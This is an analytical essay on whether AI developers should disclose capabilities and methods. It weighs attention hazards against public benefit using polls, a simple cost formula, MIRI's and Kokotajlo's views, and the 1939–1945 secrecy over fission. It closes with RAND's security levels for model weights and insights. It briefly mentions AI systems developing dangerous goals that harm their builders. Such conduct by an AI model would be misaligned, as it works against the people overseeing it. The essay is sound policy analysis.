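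Macy and Evtushenko mention two ideas scholars have used to explain why the Iranian revolution and the Soviet collapse were so surprising. One is preference falsification, in which people hide what they want. The other is pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly believe that most others disagree with them. Either can make a group look settled until shortly before it changes.

Common knowledge can also matter to investors. A startup's early backers usually need other investors to provide more money later, so their own belief in AI may not be enough to justify investing. A famous demonstration can therefore encourage investment even if no investor learns anything new about AI from it, because each now knows that the others have seen it. Publicity about known facts could speed up a race in this way too.

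Publicity can also make it easier to discuss risk. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote that many people feel uncomfortable talking about advanced AI because the subject seems too "weird". He hoped credible, reasonable discussion would make others feel free to take it seriously (*Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, on his blog Cold Takes).

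### Competition and caution

Recognition can lead to a race or to restraint, depending on what people come to believe. Karnofsky distinguished a "competition" frame from a "caution" frame for thinking about powerful AI.

People who see AI through the competition frame care most about who builds powerful AI first, because that country or company may make many of the decisions that follow. They may want to speed up the laboratories they trust, or increase investment in countries they consider less authoritarian. In the caution frame, a race could leave everyone worse off, either because AI systems develop dangerous goals or because people rush to secure power for themselves. People who take this view favour cooperation between major powers, less money for AI research, and more thought before laboratories publish their work or scale it up.

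Karnofsky saw merit in both frames, but feared that people would give too much weight to competition because it is easier to understand. He imagined trying to convince a friend that AI could be tremendously powerful within their lifetimes and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. The friend has to accept the claim about power before the danger seems worth discussing, but may then stop listening and rush to make sure the right people build AI first.

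He wrote that he had seen this happen in several significant cases, but gave no examples, so readers cannot check how common it is. He worried most about national security officials, who he thought were especially preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries.

He therefore advised against telling people only that powerful AI may arrive soon. He also warned against calling AI dangerous without explaining why, since people tend to assume that a dangerous technology is also a powerful one. He preferred to explain how an AI system could harm the people who built it, because that gives them a reason not to hurry.

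In his writing, Karnofsky discussed the danger of AI with the wrong goals before he discussed how soon advanced AI might arrive. He called his series "the most important century" partly because he expected such a long time frame to be less exciting to the people he worried about. He accepted podcast invitations but did not seek them out, reasoning that people who approached him would treat the subject more carefully.

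He rejected the argument that efforts to raise awareness of AI's dangers had done more harm than good by attracting investment. Without those efforts, he thought, there would be almost no awareness of the major risks and no community working on them. Such a world might have more time before anyone built dangerous AI, but he judged it would still be worse off.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* offers some evidence for the view he rejected. It describes the AI safety movement's early fear of starting a race as reasonable in hindsight. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned about advanced AI, yet it partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. The article argues that the movement's insularity also did harm, because it left public debate to industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals.

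OpenAI's founding shows that warnings can bring new competitors into a race, but not that raising awareness did harm overall. Whether it did depends on how soon others would have built similar systems anyway, and on how much the safety community has achieved with the extra attention. Karnofsky's answer and the opposing view both rest on a comparison with what would have happened without the warnings, which nobody can observe.

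### Concern and salience in the polls

American polls from 2025 and 2026 show that people increasingly worry about AI and expect it to matter, but rank it below many other issues. In March 2026, Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reported that 53 per cent of voters thought AI would change the way people live "a lot" in the next few years, up from 43 per cent in 2023.

Concern has risen too. Daily Kos' *Where do people fit into an AI future?* (2025) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 13 percentage points more than in 2021. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18 to 10 per cent. In the December 2025 Fox poll, 63 per cent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years.

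These trends are useful because each compares answers to the same question. Comparisons between different polls can mislead. Noah Wilson's essay calling for more public outreach about AI risk cites a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities in which 72 per cent of adults worried little or not at all. Yet the Fox figures imply that 56 per cent of voters were extremely or very worried late that year.

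Most Americans choose caution over competition when pollsters ask. Eight in ten voters in the December Fox poll preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. An AP-NORC poll from October 2026, which Daily Sabah reported in *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control*, found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

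President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Framing AI as a competition can therefore shape policy even when most of the public favours caution, particularly if few people vote on the issue.

Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) measured how important registered voters considered various issues shortly before the American elections of November 2026. Forty-four per cent said AI was very important to their vote, which placed it eleventh of 16 issues, close to gun policy (45 per cent) and abortion (46 per cent) but far behind the economy (84 per cent). However, voters could call any number of issues very important, and AI was on the list they were given.

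Fewer people rate AI as important when the question is stricter. On election day, about six in ten voters said in the AP Voter Poll that AI would do more to hurt society than to help it, but only about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor in their vote, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). In the same poll, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026).

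In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, Americans name the country's biggest problem in their own words. The series has no separate category for AI, and the closest one, "Advancement of computers/technology", never exceeded 1 per cent between April and September 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues' June 2025 survey covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

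Local effects of AI seem to move voters more. In the Pew survey, 61 per cent disliked political leaders who supported building data centres nearby, and 8 per cent liked them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, and that some winning candidates had campaigned on the issue. Voters can oppose a data centre without holding any belief about superintelligence or the best way to train a model. This kind of recognition could restrict AI companies' access to computing power even if voters learned nothing about the companies' research.

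It also seems easier to make people concerned about AI than to make them act on it. Wilson asked 100 people to read a short text about catastrophic risks from AI, and 79 per cent said they were more concerned afterwards. This is weak evidence of a lasting change, because the study had no comparison group, a fifth of the participants were his friends and family, and he surveyed them immediately after they read the text. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk had the least.

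### A steady rise or a tipping point?

Among the general public, the evidence fits a steady rise in belief and concern better than a tipping point. The share of people who told Fox they expect AI to change life a lot rose by 10 points between 2023 and March 2026, and Pew's measure of concern rose by 13 points in four years. A tipping point would probably bring much faster change, as people responded to one another. But each trend compares only two dates, so there could have been a sudden jump in between. Even a jump would not prove that people had influenced each other, because millions might have reacted separately to the same news.

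There is less evidence that salience has a tipping point. Gallup's figure stayed at or below 1 per cent for months while AI was constantly in the news. The quarter of voters who called AI crucial matches the 25 per cent in Centola's experiment only by coincidence. The confederates in that experiment all pushed for the same name and never gave up, whereas voters who call AI crucial may want different policies, and many will do nothing beyond voting.

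Few people have gone further than that. In March 2026, a protest called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco, according to Transformer. By Granovetter's reasoning, a small protest doesn't show that most people are content, since many who share the protesters' worries may be waiting for a larger crowd before they join.

National polls could also miss a cascade within a small group, such as the staff of AI companies. In July 2026, employees of these companies issued a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Publicly signing such a letter can harm someone's career, but the risk falls as more colleagues sign, much as the risk of arrest falls as a riot grows. Public signatures also make private doubts common knowledge, which may encourage people who would never have signed first.

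Whether the letter was a cascade depends on how people came to sign it. If most waited until they saw colleagues' names, it fits the threshold model. If the organisers gathered most names privately from people who would have signed anyway, the letter revealed existing opinion without changing it, though it could still start a cascade later. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on pacing AI development, but he may have been responding to the same events as the employees rather than to their letter.

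## Whether wide recognition removes the reason for silence

The early argument for silence was that disclosure could draw into the race laboratories and governments that had not yet noticed AI's potential. Most of them had noticed by 2026. The saturation argument is that if nearly every organisation capable of building powerful AI already believes it is important, one more disclosure convinces almost nobody, so the attention hazard falls towards zero. Disclosure still has benefits, because outside scientists can find mistakes and governments can use a warning to prepare. A developer that had good reason to keep quiet in 2019 may therefore have good reason to speak now.

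### A worked illustration

Suppose $N$ actors, such as companies and governments, are capable of joining the race, and a share $s$ of them already believe they should. A disclosure convinces a share $c$ of the rest, and each newcomer costs the world $d$ months that it could have spent preparing for powerful AI. The attention cost, in months of lost preparation, is

$$N(1-s)cd$$

The disclosure may also give rivals technical help, which costs a further $t$ months however many actors are already convinced. If $b$ is the benefit of the disclosure, also in months, then disclosing is worthwhile when

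$$N(1-s)cd + t < b$$

For illustration, suppose there are 20 capable actors, with $c=0.1$, $d=1$, $t=0.5$ and $b=1$. When a tenth of the actors are already convinced, 18 are not, and the disclosure convinces 1.8 of them on average. The total loss is 2.3 months, more than twice the benefit. When nine tenths are already convinced, only two remain, the total loss falls to 0.7 months, and the developer should disclose. The loss equals the benefit when 15 of the 20 are already convinced.

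Now let $t$ be 2. Even if every capable actor is already convinced, the disclosure loses two months and gains one, so it is a net loss at any level of recognition. Recognition can change whether disclosure is worthwhile only when the technical help is worth less than the benefit. The saturation argument may therefore justify reporting an accident or announcing what a model can do, but it does not weaken the case against publishing a valuable training method.

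The illustration so far assumes that a disclosure always convinces the same share $c$ of the doubters. That share could jump near a tipping point, because many actors may be waiting for a few more to move first. The table compares a constant $c$ with one that rises and then falls, as it might if the last doubters were unusually stubborn.

| Share already convinced | Actors not yet convinced | Total cost if $c$ stays at 0.1 | $c$ with a tipping point | Total cost with a tipping point |
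|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 2.3 months | 0.02 | 0.86 months |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.5 months | 0.4 | 4.5 months |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.7 months | 0.1 | 0.7 months |

With a tipping point, disclosure does more good than harm at the start, when few people are listening, and at the end, when few are left to convince. In between, the harm peaks and is more than four times the benefit. So rising recognition does not by itself make disclosure safer, and may mean that the dangerous period has just begun.

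The low harm shown in the table's first row could also mislead a developer. A disclosure that convinces one laboratory early may bring others closer to their thresholds. To account for this, $c$ would have to include everyone who eventually joins because of the disclosure, and nobody can measure that in advance.

### The case that the secret is out

*Just Pivot to AI*, a 2023 forum post by the pseudonymous writer sapphire, makes an early version of the saturation argument. It calls the scaling hypothesis a "Thielian secret", after the investor Peter Thiel, meaning an important truth that few people believe despite public evidence for it. According to sapphire, it took ChatGPT to convince Meta's AI researchers that scaling up existing methods might lead to superhuman intelligence, and Meta then held internal meetings to sound the alarm.

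As long as few people believed the hypothesis, sapphire considered it very unethical to do anything that might convince others. Even a harmless AI project could do that, so sapphire had urged people not to work on AI at all. One could have objected at the time that the secret was already obvious, or that OpenAI would convince everyone anyway. Sapphire answered that there had still been some hope that OpenAI would become less reckless.

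ChatGPT ended that hope. Sapphire now thought an arms race had begun and that the companies in it would soon convince many of the remaining doubters, including the government of some hostile country. One more AI project would therefore do little to change who believed in scaling, and it might help steer the technology in a good direction.

Sapphire still thought it was probably bad to work on making models more capable at a leading laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic, because one big advance could use up much of the time left to prepare. The post's example is the switch to ReLU, a simple mathematical function that made deep neural networks easier to train. In the formula's terms, sapphire believed the attention cost had fallen sharply but $t$ had not.

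The post contains a second reason for a low attention cost, separate from the number of doubters. If other companies are about to convince a doubter anyway, a disclosure only convinces that doubter slightly sooner, so $d$ is small. This reason is weaker when the doubter might otherwise have stayed unconvinced for years.

The claim that ChatGPT convinced Meta is too simple, because Meta had released OPT-175B, its counterpart to GPT-3, in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. It already knew how to build a large language model and thought one was worth the expense. If sapphire is right about the internal meetings, ChatGPT changed Meta's view of how far the method could go and how urgently to pursue it. A company can believe in scaling enough to build one model, but not enough to reorganise itself around it. The formula leaves out this partial belief because it treats each actor as either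 convinced or not.

### Kokotajlo on rivals who are already racing

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, explained in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) why he had changed his mind about openness. He used to think openness would lead to an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners on safety or using AI aggressively to seize power. He had expected rivals to speed up whenever a developer announced a milestone towards AGI. He now thought they would be "racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless".

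Kokotajlo's claim is bolder than sapphire's. If few doubters remain, a disclosure brings in few newcomers, but it might still spur on companies that are already competing. Kokotajlo claims that these companies are already working nearly as hard as they can, so news of a rival's success cannot speed them up much.

He also expected the Chinese government to find out what American laboratories were doing even if the American public did not. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. A company that published its capabilities and its safety case (its argument that a system is safe enough to use) would mostly tell China things it already knew from spying and hacking, or that would not help it go faster. He thought project leaders and the executive branch would tend to exaggerate the harm of such disclosures.

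His case for openness also rests on oversight and the danger of concentrated power, so he could favour disclosure even if the attention it drew did more than negligible harm. He wrote that he was not confident in his conclusions.

Kokotajlo himself expected the leaders of an AGI project to hide their progress, partly because they would fear competitors "racing harder to catch up". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that rivals are already going as fast as they can, because if the leaders are right, their competitors could go faster. But the leaders could be wrong, or they could be citing competitors to hide the other motives he listed, such as the fear of a government shutdown.

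Kokotajlo also guessed that companies typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after they first had it. If a company will announce a capability anyway, disclosing it immediately gives rivals only those few months of extra notice. But he expected companies to keep AGI secret for longer, which would make early disclosure more useful to the public and more informative to rivals.

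### MIRI's turn to the public

In 2018, MIRI made non-disclosure the default for its new results. It changed its strategy after ChatGPT was released. Harlan Stewart, a member of its communications team, wrote in the institute's newsletter in 2024 that its new top priority was "broad public communication and policy change". He explained that MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time, and more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

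MIRI explicitly linked the second reason to changed public attention. It had found the public and policymakers more receptive to arguments about extinction than it expected, which it attributed partly to the release of ChatGPT. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote an article for TIME that was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week. In December 2023, MIRI's Malo Bourgon attended a Senate forum on doomsday scenarios, where Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking everyone present how likely they thought such a scenario was.

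The pessimism about alignment had other causes. MIRI thought there had been little technical progress, and the abilities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had surprised some of its staff. These were reasons to look for a new strategy even without public interest, though perhaps not reasons to choose public communication. At least one staff member disagreed with that choice and thought MIRI could contribute more through research in the long run.

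MIRI's reasoning differs from the saturation argument because MIRI still wanted to alert people, and thought that more of them would now respond by supporting restraint. In the formula, this is a rise in $b$ rather than a fall in the attention cost. MIRI's reasoning therefore does not prove that silence has become pointless. An organisation could reach the same conclusion while many capable actors were still unconvinced, as long as it expected its message to produce more caution than competition.

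The change also concerned MIRI's view of the danger, which it began to publicise, rather than its technical results. Stewart did not announce an end to MIRI's practice of withholding those results, a practice that had never depended much on whether outsiders recognised AI's importance. MIRI probably had less to withhold than before, though, because by the end of 2020 it had concluded that the research push it began in 2017 had largely failed.

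### Did ChatGPT do more good than harm?

ChatGPT made AI's importance obvious to a huge number of people at once. In 2023, people worried about AI risk disagreed over whether the benefits of that awareness outweighed the risks of the investment it attracted.

Those who welcomed the launch argued that the public would never have become so concerned without a demonstration that anyone could try. They doubted the concern could have come without the hype, since the hype was much of what made people call for regulation. They also thought a surge of money was inevitable once AI research reached a certain point, and that it was better for this to happen early, while there was still time to bring the technology under control.

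Critics agreed that ChatGPT had raised awareness, but thought it had increased investment in AI's capabilities far more than in safety. OpenAI had already made a similar model, text-davinci-002, publicly available, though not in a form that most people would use, and safety researchers were doing useful work on it. The critics thought ChatGPT gave these researchers little that they lacked and left them with less time. They accepted that OpenAI had not foreseen the scale of the reaction, but blamed a culture of releasing things too freely.

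Both sides described ChatGPT in much the same way, as a familiar kind of model that reached a much larger audience. Its release is therefore unusually good evidence that attention can matter on its own. Rivals learned little from it about how to build a language model, but they learned how many people wanted to use one and that everyone else had noticed the demand too.

The claim that early hype is better than late hype depends on whether investors or legislators make better use of the time. Investors can move money within weeks, while legislation often takes years, so early hype may produce many new models before it produces any rules. But rules take just as long to write if the hype comes later, when the models are more dangerous. The Senate forum, held a year after the launch, shows that politicians had started to pay attention, but not that they acted quickly enough to offset the effects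 of the new investment.

Even someone who thinks the launch did net harm could accept the saturation argument today. Most of the harm came from reaching investors and companies that had underestimated language models, and they already know about ChatGPT. A later launch would repeat the harm only if important actors remained unconvinced, or if those already convinced could be persuaded to do more.

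### Who is left to convince

The formula treats all newcomers alike, but the last few doubters could matter more than all the others. Suppose that two actors remain unconvinced and a disclosure has a one in ten chance of convincing each of them. One is a company whose entry would shorten preparation by a month, and the other is a government whose entry would shorten it by 12. The expected loss from attention is then 1.3 months, rather than the 0.2 it would be if each entry shortened preparation by one month. With $t=0.5$, the total is 1.8 months, and disclosure is no longer worthwhile even though nine tenths of capable actors are already convinced. A newcomer without much computing power, such as EleutherAI in 2020, would hardly affect the result.

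Governments still needed more convincing after sapphire declared the secret out. In *All of sapphire's Comments + Replies*, a page of the writer's contributions to the Effective Altruism Forum, sapphire despairs over a congressional report, fearing it would start an arms race and make war more likely. Sapphire thought many important people had read a 2024 report by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who urged the United States to stay ahead of China, and held the effective altruism movement partly responsible. Another user questioned this, replying that the movement's consensus seemed to be against starting a conflict between great powers.

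If sapphire was right about Aschenbrenner's influence, a publication helped to draw a major government into the race more than a year after ChatGPT. The American government no longer needs convincing that AI is important, since by June 2026 the White House was deciding which customers could use GPT-5.6. Other governments are harder to judge. A commenter on the same forum page said there was very little evidence that China was racing to build AGI, and compared the belief that it was to the "missile gap", when Americans wrongly thought during the Cold War that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. The comment dates from the dispute over the congressional report, so it is poor evidence about China in 2026. But it shows that people who agreed a race was dangerous could disagree about whether one of the two main rivals had joined it.

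Kokotajlo's point about spies only partly settles this. Spies can tell a government what an American laboratory has built, but the government still has to decide how much to spend in response. A public success may put more pressure on its leaders than a spy's secret report, because their citizens and officials have seen it too.

Companies that already believe in AI can also increase their spending. Google already owned DeepMind when it invested 300 million dollars in Anthropic. That investment may not have been a reaction to any disclosure, but it shows that a company can commit more money to AI long after recognising its importance. Similarly, an impressive result might persuade a fund to double a stake it would have kept anyway.

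Kokotajlo proposed that companies publish internal measurements of their models' abilities, give thousands of outside researchers access to the models, and let employees speak freely about safety. Critics thought this would point competitors towards promising research, help them raise very large sums, and let them train their own models on a leading model's answers, which is known as distillation. The first two effects can speed up a company that has been competing for years.

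They also noted that American companies probably do not spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. A foreign intelligence service may therefore already know something that an American competitor does not. If so, the comparison with the Manhattan Project shows only that disclosure gives little to the best-informed foreign rival. American competitors also often learn of a rival's progress, because researchers gossip and change jobs, but they may learn of it later or in less detail.

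Defenders of the proposals replied that requiring every company to disclose has a different effect from one company choosing to. A company that discloses alone gives its rivals an advantage, so it would rather not. A rule for all companies would narrow the gaps between them, and how much harm that does depends on whether American companies spend more on safety when their American rivals are further behind. If they don't, the harm is smaller than the early argument assumed.

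It could still matter which companies gain most. One critic wanted information to flow from reckless companies to careful ones, not the reverse. If companies that guard their secrets well also tend to spend more on safety, a disclosure rule would take the most information from the careful ones. The same critic saw a 2 to 20 per cent chance that public pressure would reduce overall spending on safety, because publicity, legal and economic questions would take up attention. On these estimates $b$ is probably positive, but a developer should not assume that it is.

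Defenders also thought that investors and people in the industry basically knew what was happening inside the laboratories. The wider public had heard similar claims but could dismiss them as hype because they did not come from a credible source. If this is right, official disclosure mainly informs people who could not join the race anyway. This is a better argument for openness than the claim that everyone already recognizes AI's importance, because it requires only that potential competitors know more than everyone else.

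The argument works less well for new discoveries. Before 2020 the main secret was that scaling worked, which nearly all capable actors now accept. But with each surprising new capability, most rivals may at first be unconvinced that they can match it. The share $s$ who are already convinced can therefore be close to 1 for the claim that AI matters and close to 0 for the claim that a particular new technique works.

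News that a task can be done helps rivals more when the method is obvious. If there is one natural way to attempt the task, the news may be nearly enough for them to reproduce the result. If success required a clever trick, the news may prompt hundreds of capable people to look for it, but they still have to find it. General excitement about AI reduces the value of secrecy in the first case, because rivals will probably try the obvious approach anyway. Secrecy keeps more of its value in the second case, because rivals who haven't heard the news may not know there is anything to look for.

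### A convenient conclusion

"The secret is out" appeals to anyone who already wanted to work on AI or publish an impressive result. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *Just Pivot to AI* could not see why the secret being out was a reason to work on "cool AI projects", and asked whether this meant applying AI or making it more capable. The post has a gap here, because the fact that a project would draw little extra attention to AI removes one objection to it but doesn't show that it would do any good.

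Sapphire's argument also relied on a bet that alignment would turn out not to be very hard. If it was hard, sapphire thought, there was too little time left and everyone would die anyway, so people should concentrate on making the easier case go well. Tamsin Leake objected that this ignored the odds. If $p$ is the probability that alignment is hard, one should compare $p$ times the value of one's work if alignment is hard with $1-p$ times its value if alignment is easy. If $p$ is 0.8, work aimed at the easy case is the better choice only if it would do more than four times as much good in that case as work aimed at the hard case would do in the hard case. Leake thought that work on the hard case still came out ahead. This dispute doesn't depend on who has heard of scaling, so sapphire's new view of AI projects depended on much more than the secret being out.

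A forum user called wolframhead voiced the suspicion of motivated reasoning more directly, accusing people who had warned about AI of building it anyway because the work was interesting and offered a path to power. Wolframhead thought that being a capabilities researcher in 2020 had done a lot of harm, but added that "maybe now it's okay. Cat's out of the bag." Even this harsh critic of the earlier choices was willing to excuse the same work once enough people had noticed AI. But public awareness does not stop that work from giving technical help to the race.

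People also made similar arguments long before they were clearly true. Connor Leahy used one to defend EleutherAI's models when, on sapphire's account, Meta had yet to be convinced. If people can make the argument in any year, whatever rivals believe, it is not really about recognition. To rely on saturation, a developer should be able to name the actors capable of joining the race, give some evidence that they are already committed, and explain why the disclosure would not persuade them to spend more. The developer also needs to estimate separately how much the disclosure would help rivals technically, because a rival can be convinced that AI matters without knowing how to build a better model.

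## Why recognition can call for tighter secrecy over technical detail

The saturation argument is about organisations that do not yet see AI as important, but recognition also changes the behaviour of those that do. A government that expects AI to shift the balance of power has more reason to send spies into laboratories. A company that has raised billions of dollars to build a competing model can immediately use a rival's training method. A criminal who has seen what the best models can do may want a copy without safeguards. If recognition increases the number, resources and motivation of people who would steal or misuse technical details, developers should guard those details more closely as recognition spreads.

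The formula for the saturation argument treated technical help to rivals as a fixed cost, $t$. But this help is worth most to actors who are already trying to build powerful AI, so its cost should grow as more of them join in. Suppose that each actor who is already convinced uses a disclosure in a way that costs the world $u$ months of preparation. Each unconvinced actor still costs an average of $cd$ months, so the total loss is

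$$N[(1-s)cd + su]$$

The loss falls as recognition spreads if $u$ is smaller than $cd$, and rises if $u$ is larger.

This example again has 20 actors, with $cd=0.1$. An accident report gives rivals almost no technical help, so $u$ is 0.01. As the share of actors who are convinced rises from 10% to 90%, the loss falls from 1.8 months to 0.4. For a valuable training method, $u$ is 0.3, and the same increase raises the loss from 2.4 months to 5.6. The numbers are invented, but they show how someone can accept the saturation argument for accident reports and still want more secrecy about training methods.

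### Fission research from 1939 to 1942

Nuclear physicists faced a similar choice just before the Second World War. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium hit by neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split, a process they called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each fission released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, a chain reaction might power a bomb.

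Szilard wanted to keep the evidence from Nazi Germany. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory in Paris was studying the same question, and suggested that they might withhold results. Joliot-Curie's team reported in *Nature* in March that fission did release neutrons. Szilard and his colleagues at Columbia University had found this too but held back their own papers while they tried to persuade the French to stop publishing. Joliot-Curie refused, and on 22 April his team published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission, which was too high but made a chain reaction look feasible. By the end of the month, German scientists had written to their government about nuclear explosives.

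A voluntary agreement of this kind works only if every capable laboratory joins. One refusal ended Szilard's, and the Americans published their own results that April.

A second attempt, made after war had broken out, went better. In 1940 American physicists set up a committee to review papers on uranium, and journals held back the sensitive ones. Szilard also persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured impure graphite and concluded that graphite absorbed too many. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's error mattered, since some German scientists suspected the impurities and the cost of purer graphite was another reason to reject it. Still, Fermi's measurement is probably the best example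 of physicists withholding a single number that a rival needed and then got wrong.

The halt in publication also hinted at the secret work. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for responses to his discovery that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

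The Soviet government resumed work on uranium that September. Flerov's letter was not the only reason, because Soviet spies had already obtained British reports on a uranium bomb in 1941. But his reasoning was sound, because an outsider who knows that a subject is promising can learn a lot when its best researchers suddenly stop publishing. An AI laboratory that usually publishes but stops writing about one technique risks revealing that the technique is important. A rule that delays all papers in a broad area reveals less, because it covers dull results as well as important ones.

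### From the bomb's existence to its engineering

Until August 1945 the United States tried to hide that it was building an atomic bomb at all, even from most of Congress. The destruction of Hiroshima on 6 August made that impossible. Six days later the government released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, now known as the Smyth Report.

The Smyth Report explained the physics of fission and the history of the Manhattan Project, including how the United States had produced plutonium in reactors and separated uranium isotopes by several methods. It left out implosion, the Nagasaki bomb's method of squeezing plutonium with explosives, along with most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering that made the factories work.

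Smyth wanted citizens to know enough to decide what their country should do with the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted scientists returning to their universities to know exactly what they could discuss. The report therefore informed the public about the bomb while limiting what the people who had worked on it could say.

It also gave foreign governments some technical help. A reader could learn which expensive routes had succeeded and avoid paying to explore the others, much as a rival laboratory can learn from which published techniques a competitor chooses. The Soviet Union soon printed a translation, but its spies provided better information. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed that design.

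President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It defined "restricted data" as covering the manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and the use of that material to generate power. All such data was secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it was safe to publish. Passing it on with intent to harm the United States could carry the death penalty. Congress revised the act in 1954, and the revised law still classifies weapons designs by default.

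After the bomb became public, secrecy no longer covered its existence but still covered its engineering, and an understanding among scientists became a law that bound everyone. This is what one would expect from the argument for tighter secrecy, but it doesn't prove that the stricter rules were wise. Congress was also reacting to news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and many Americans hoped to keep their monopoly on the bomb, which lasted only four years. The law even cut off Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb, and Britain tested its own in 1952.

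### Where the comparison with AI fails

A stolen bomb design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium, and making these takes large factories that are hard to hide. Stolen model weights are closer to a stolen bomb, except that the thief can copy them indefinitely and the owner still has the original. A stolen training method is more like the bomb design, because the thief needs a lot of computing power to use it.

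Atomic secrets also stayed useful for longer. A bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city today, while an AI model that led the field three years ago is now far behind the best. Secrecy about AI methods can therefore delay others for less time.

The Manhattan Project had one customer, and nobody outside the project could test its product. AI companies sell access to their models to the public, so rivals can study how a model behaves and train their own models on its answers. Engineers also move between competing AI companies, which few wartime bomb designers could do.

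Some AI research also differs from nuclear research in that it helps defenders directly, as when a method for finding software flaws lets a company fix its own. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) suggest that publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan more able to destroy each other's cities without helping either to protect itself, since centrifuge designs are no help in building shelters. They add that nuclear weapons can deter attack, which complicates the example.

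### Stealing a model and stealing a method

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, explains why weights are an attractive target for theft. Training a frontier model takes data, algorithms and huge amounts of computing power. GPT-4 reportedly cost 78 million dollars to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly 200 million. Someone who steals the weights can skip training and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND estimated that running it costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The developer cannot monitor how the thief uses the model or cut off access.

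A stolen algorithmic insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, even though it doesn't give them a working model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. An adversary who had obtained this technique before it was published would have gained an advantage that compounded with each new generation of models.

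Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who stole a year's worth of insights could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power.

That is a large saving, but it may not be enough to catch up. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A threefold gain in efficiency would shrink a tenfold disadvantage to a little over threefold. A thief with as much computing power as the victim could gain much more, which is one reason a method is more dangerous when a major rival has it than when a small group does.

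Weights are also easier to guard than insights. They take up terabytes of storage, so a large transfer may set off an alarm, and most employees can use a model without being able to copy it. Insights are spread across code, documents, slides and people's memories, and some fit into a few sentences. Experts at a May 2025 RAND workshop said that even a transformative idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They rated approaches that exploit people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest.

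Growing public recognition of AI's importance raises the risk that technical details will leak, because it gives more people a reason to listen in. Companies may also grow to meet the demand that recognition brings, so more employees may need to know a method.

### How well laboratories can keep a secret

RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, proposed five security levels for model weights, each corresponding to a more capable class of attacker. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's company, counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to attack insights and set out five matching levels of protection.

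| Level | Attackers to stop | What protecting insights requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Industry best practice, with little extra burden |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Formal classification of data, insider-threat programmes and divided networks |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in standard operations | Isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication |
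| 5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | Still stricter separation of people and projects, perhaps with government help |

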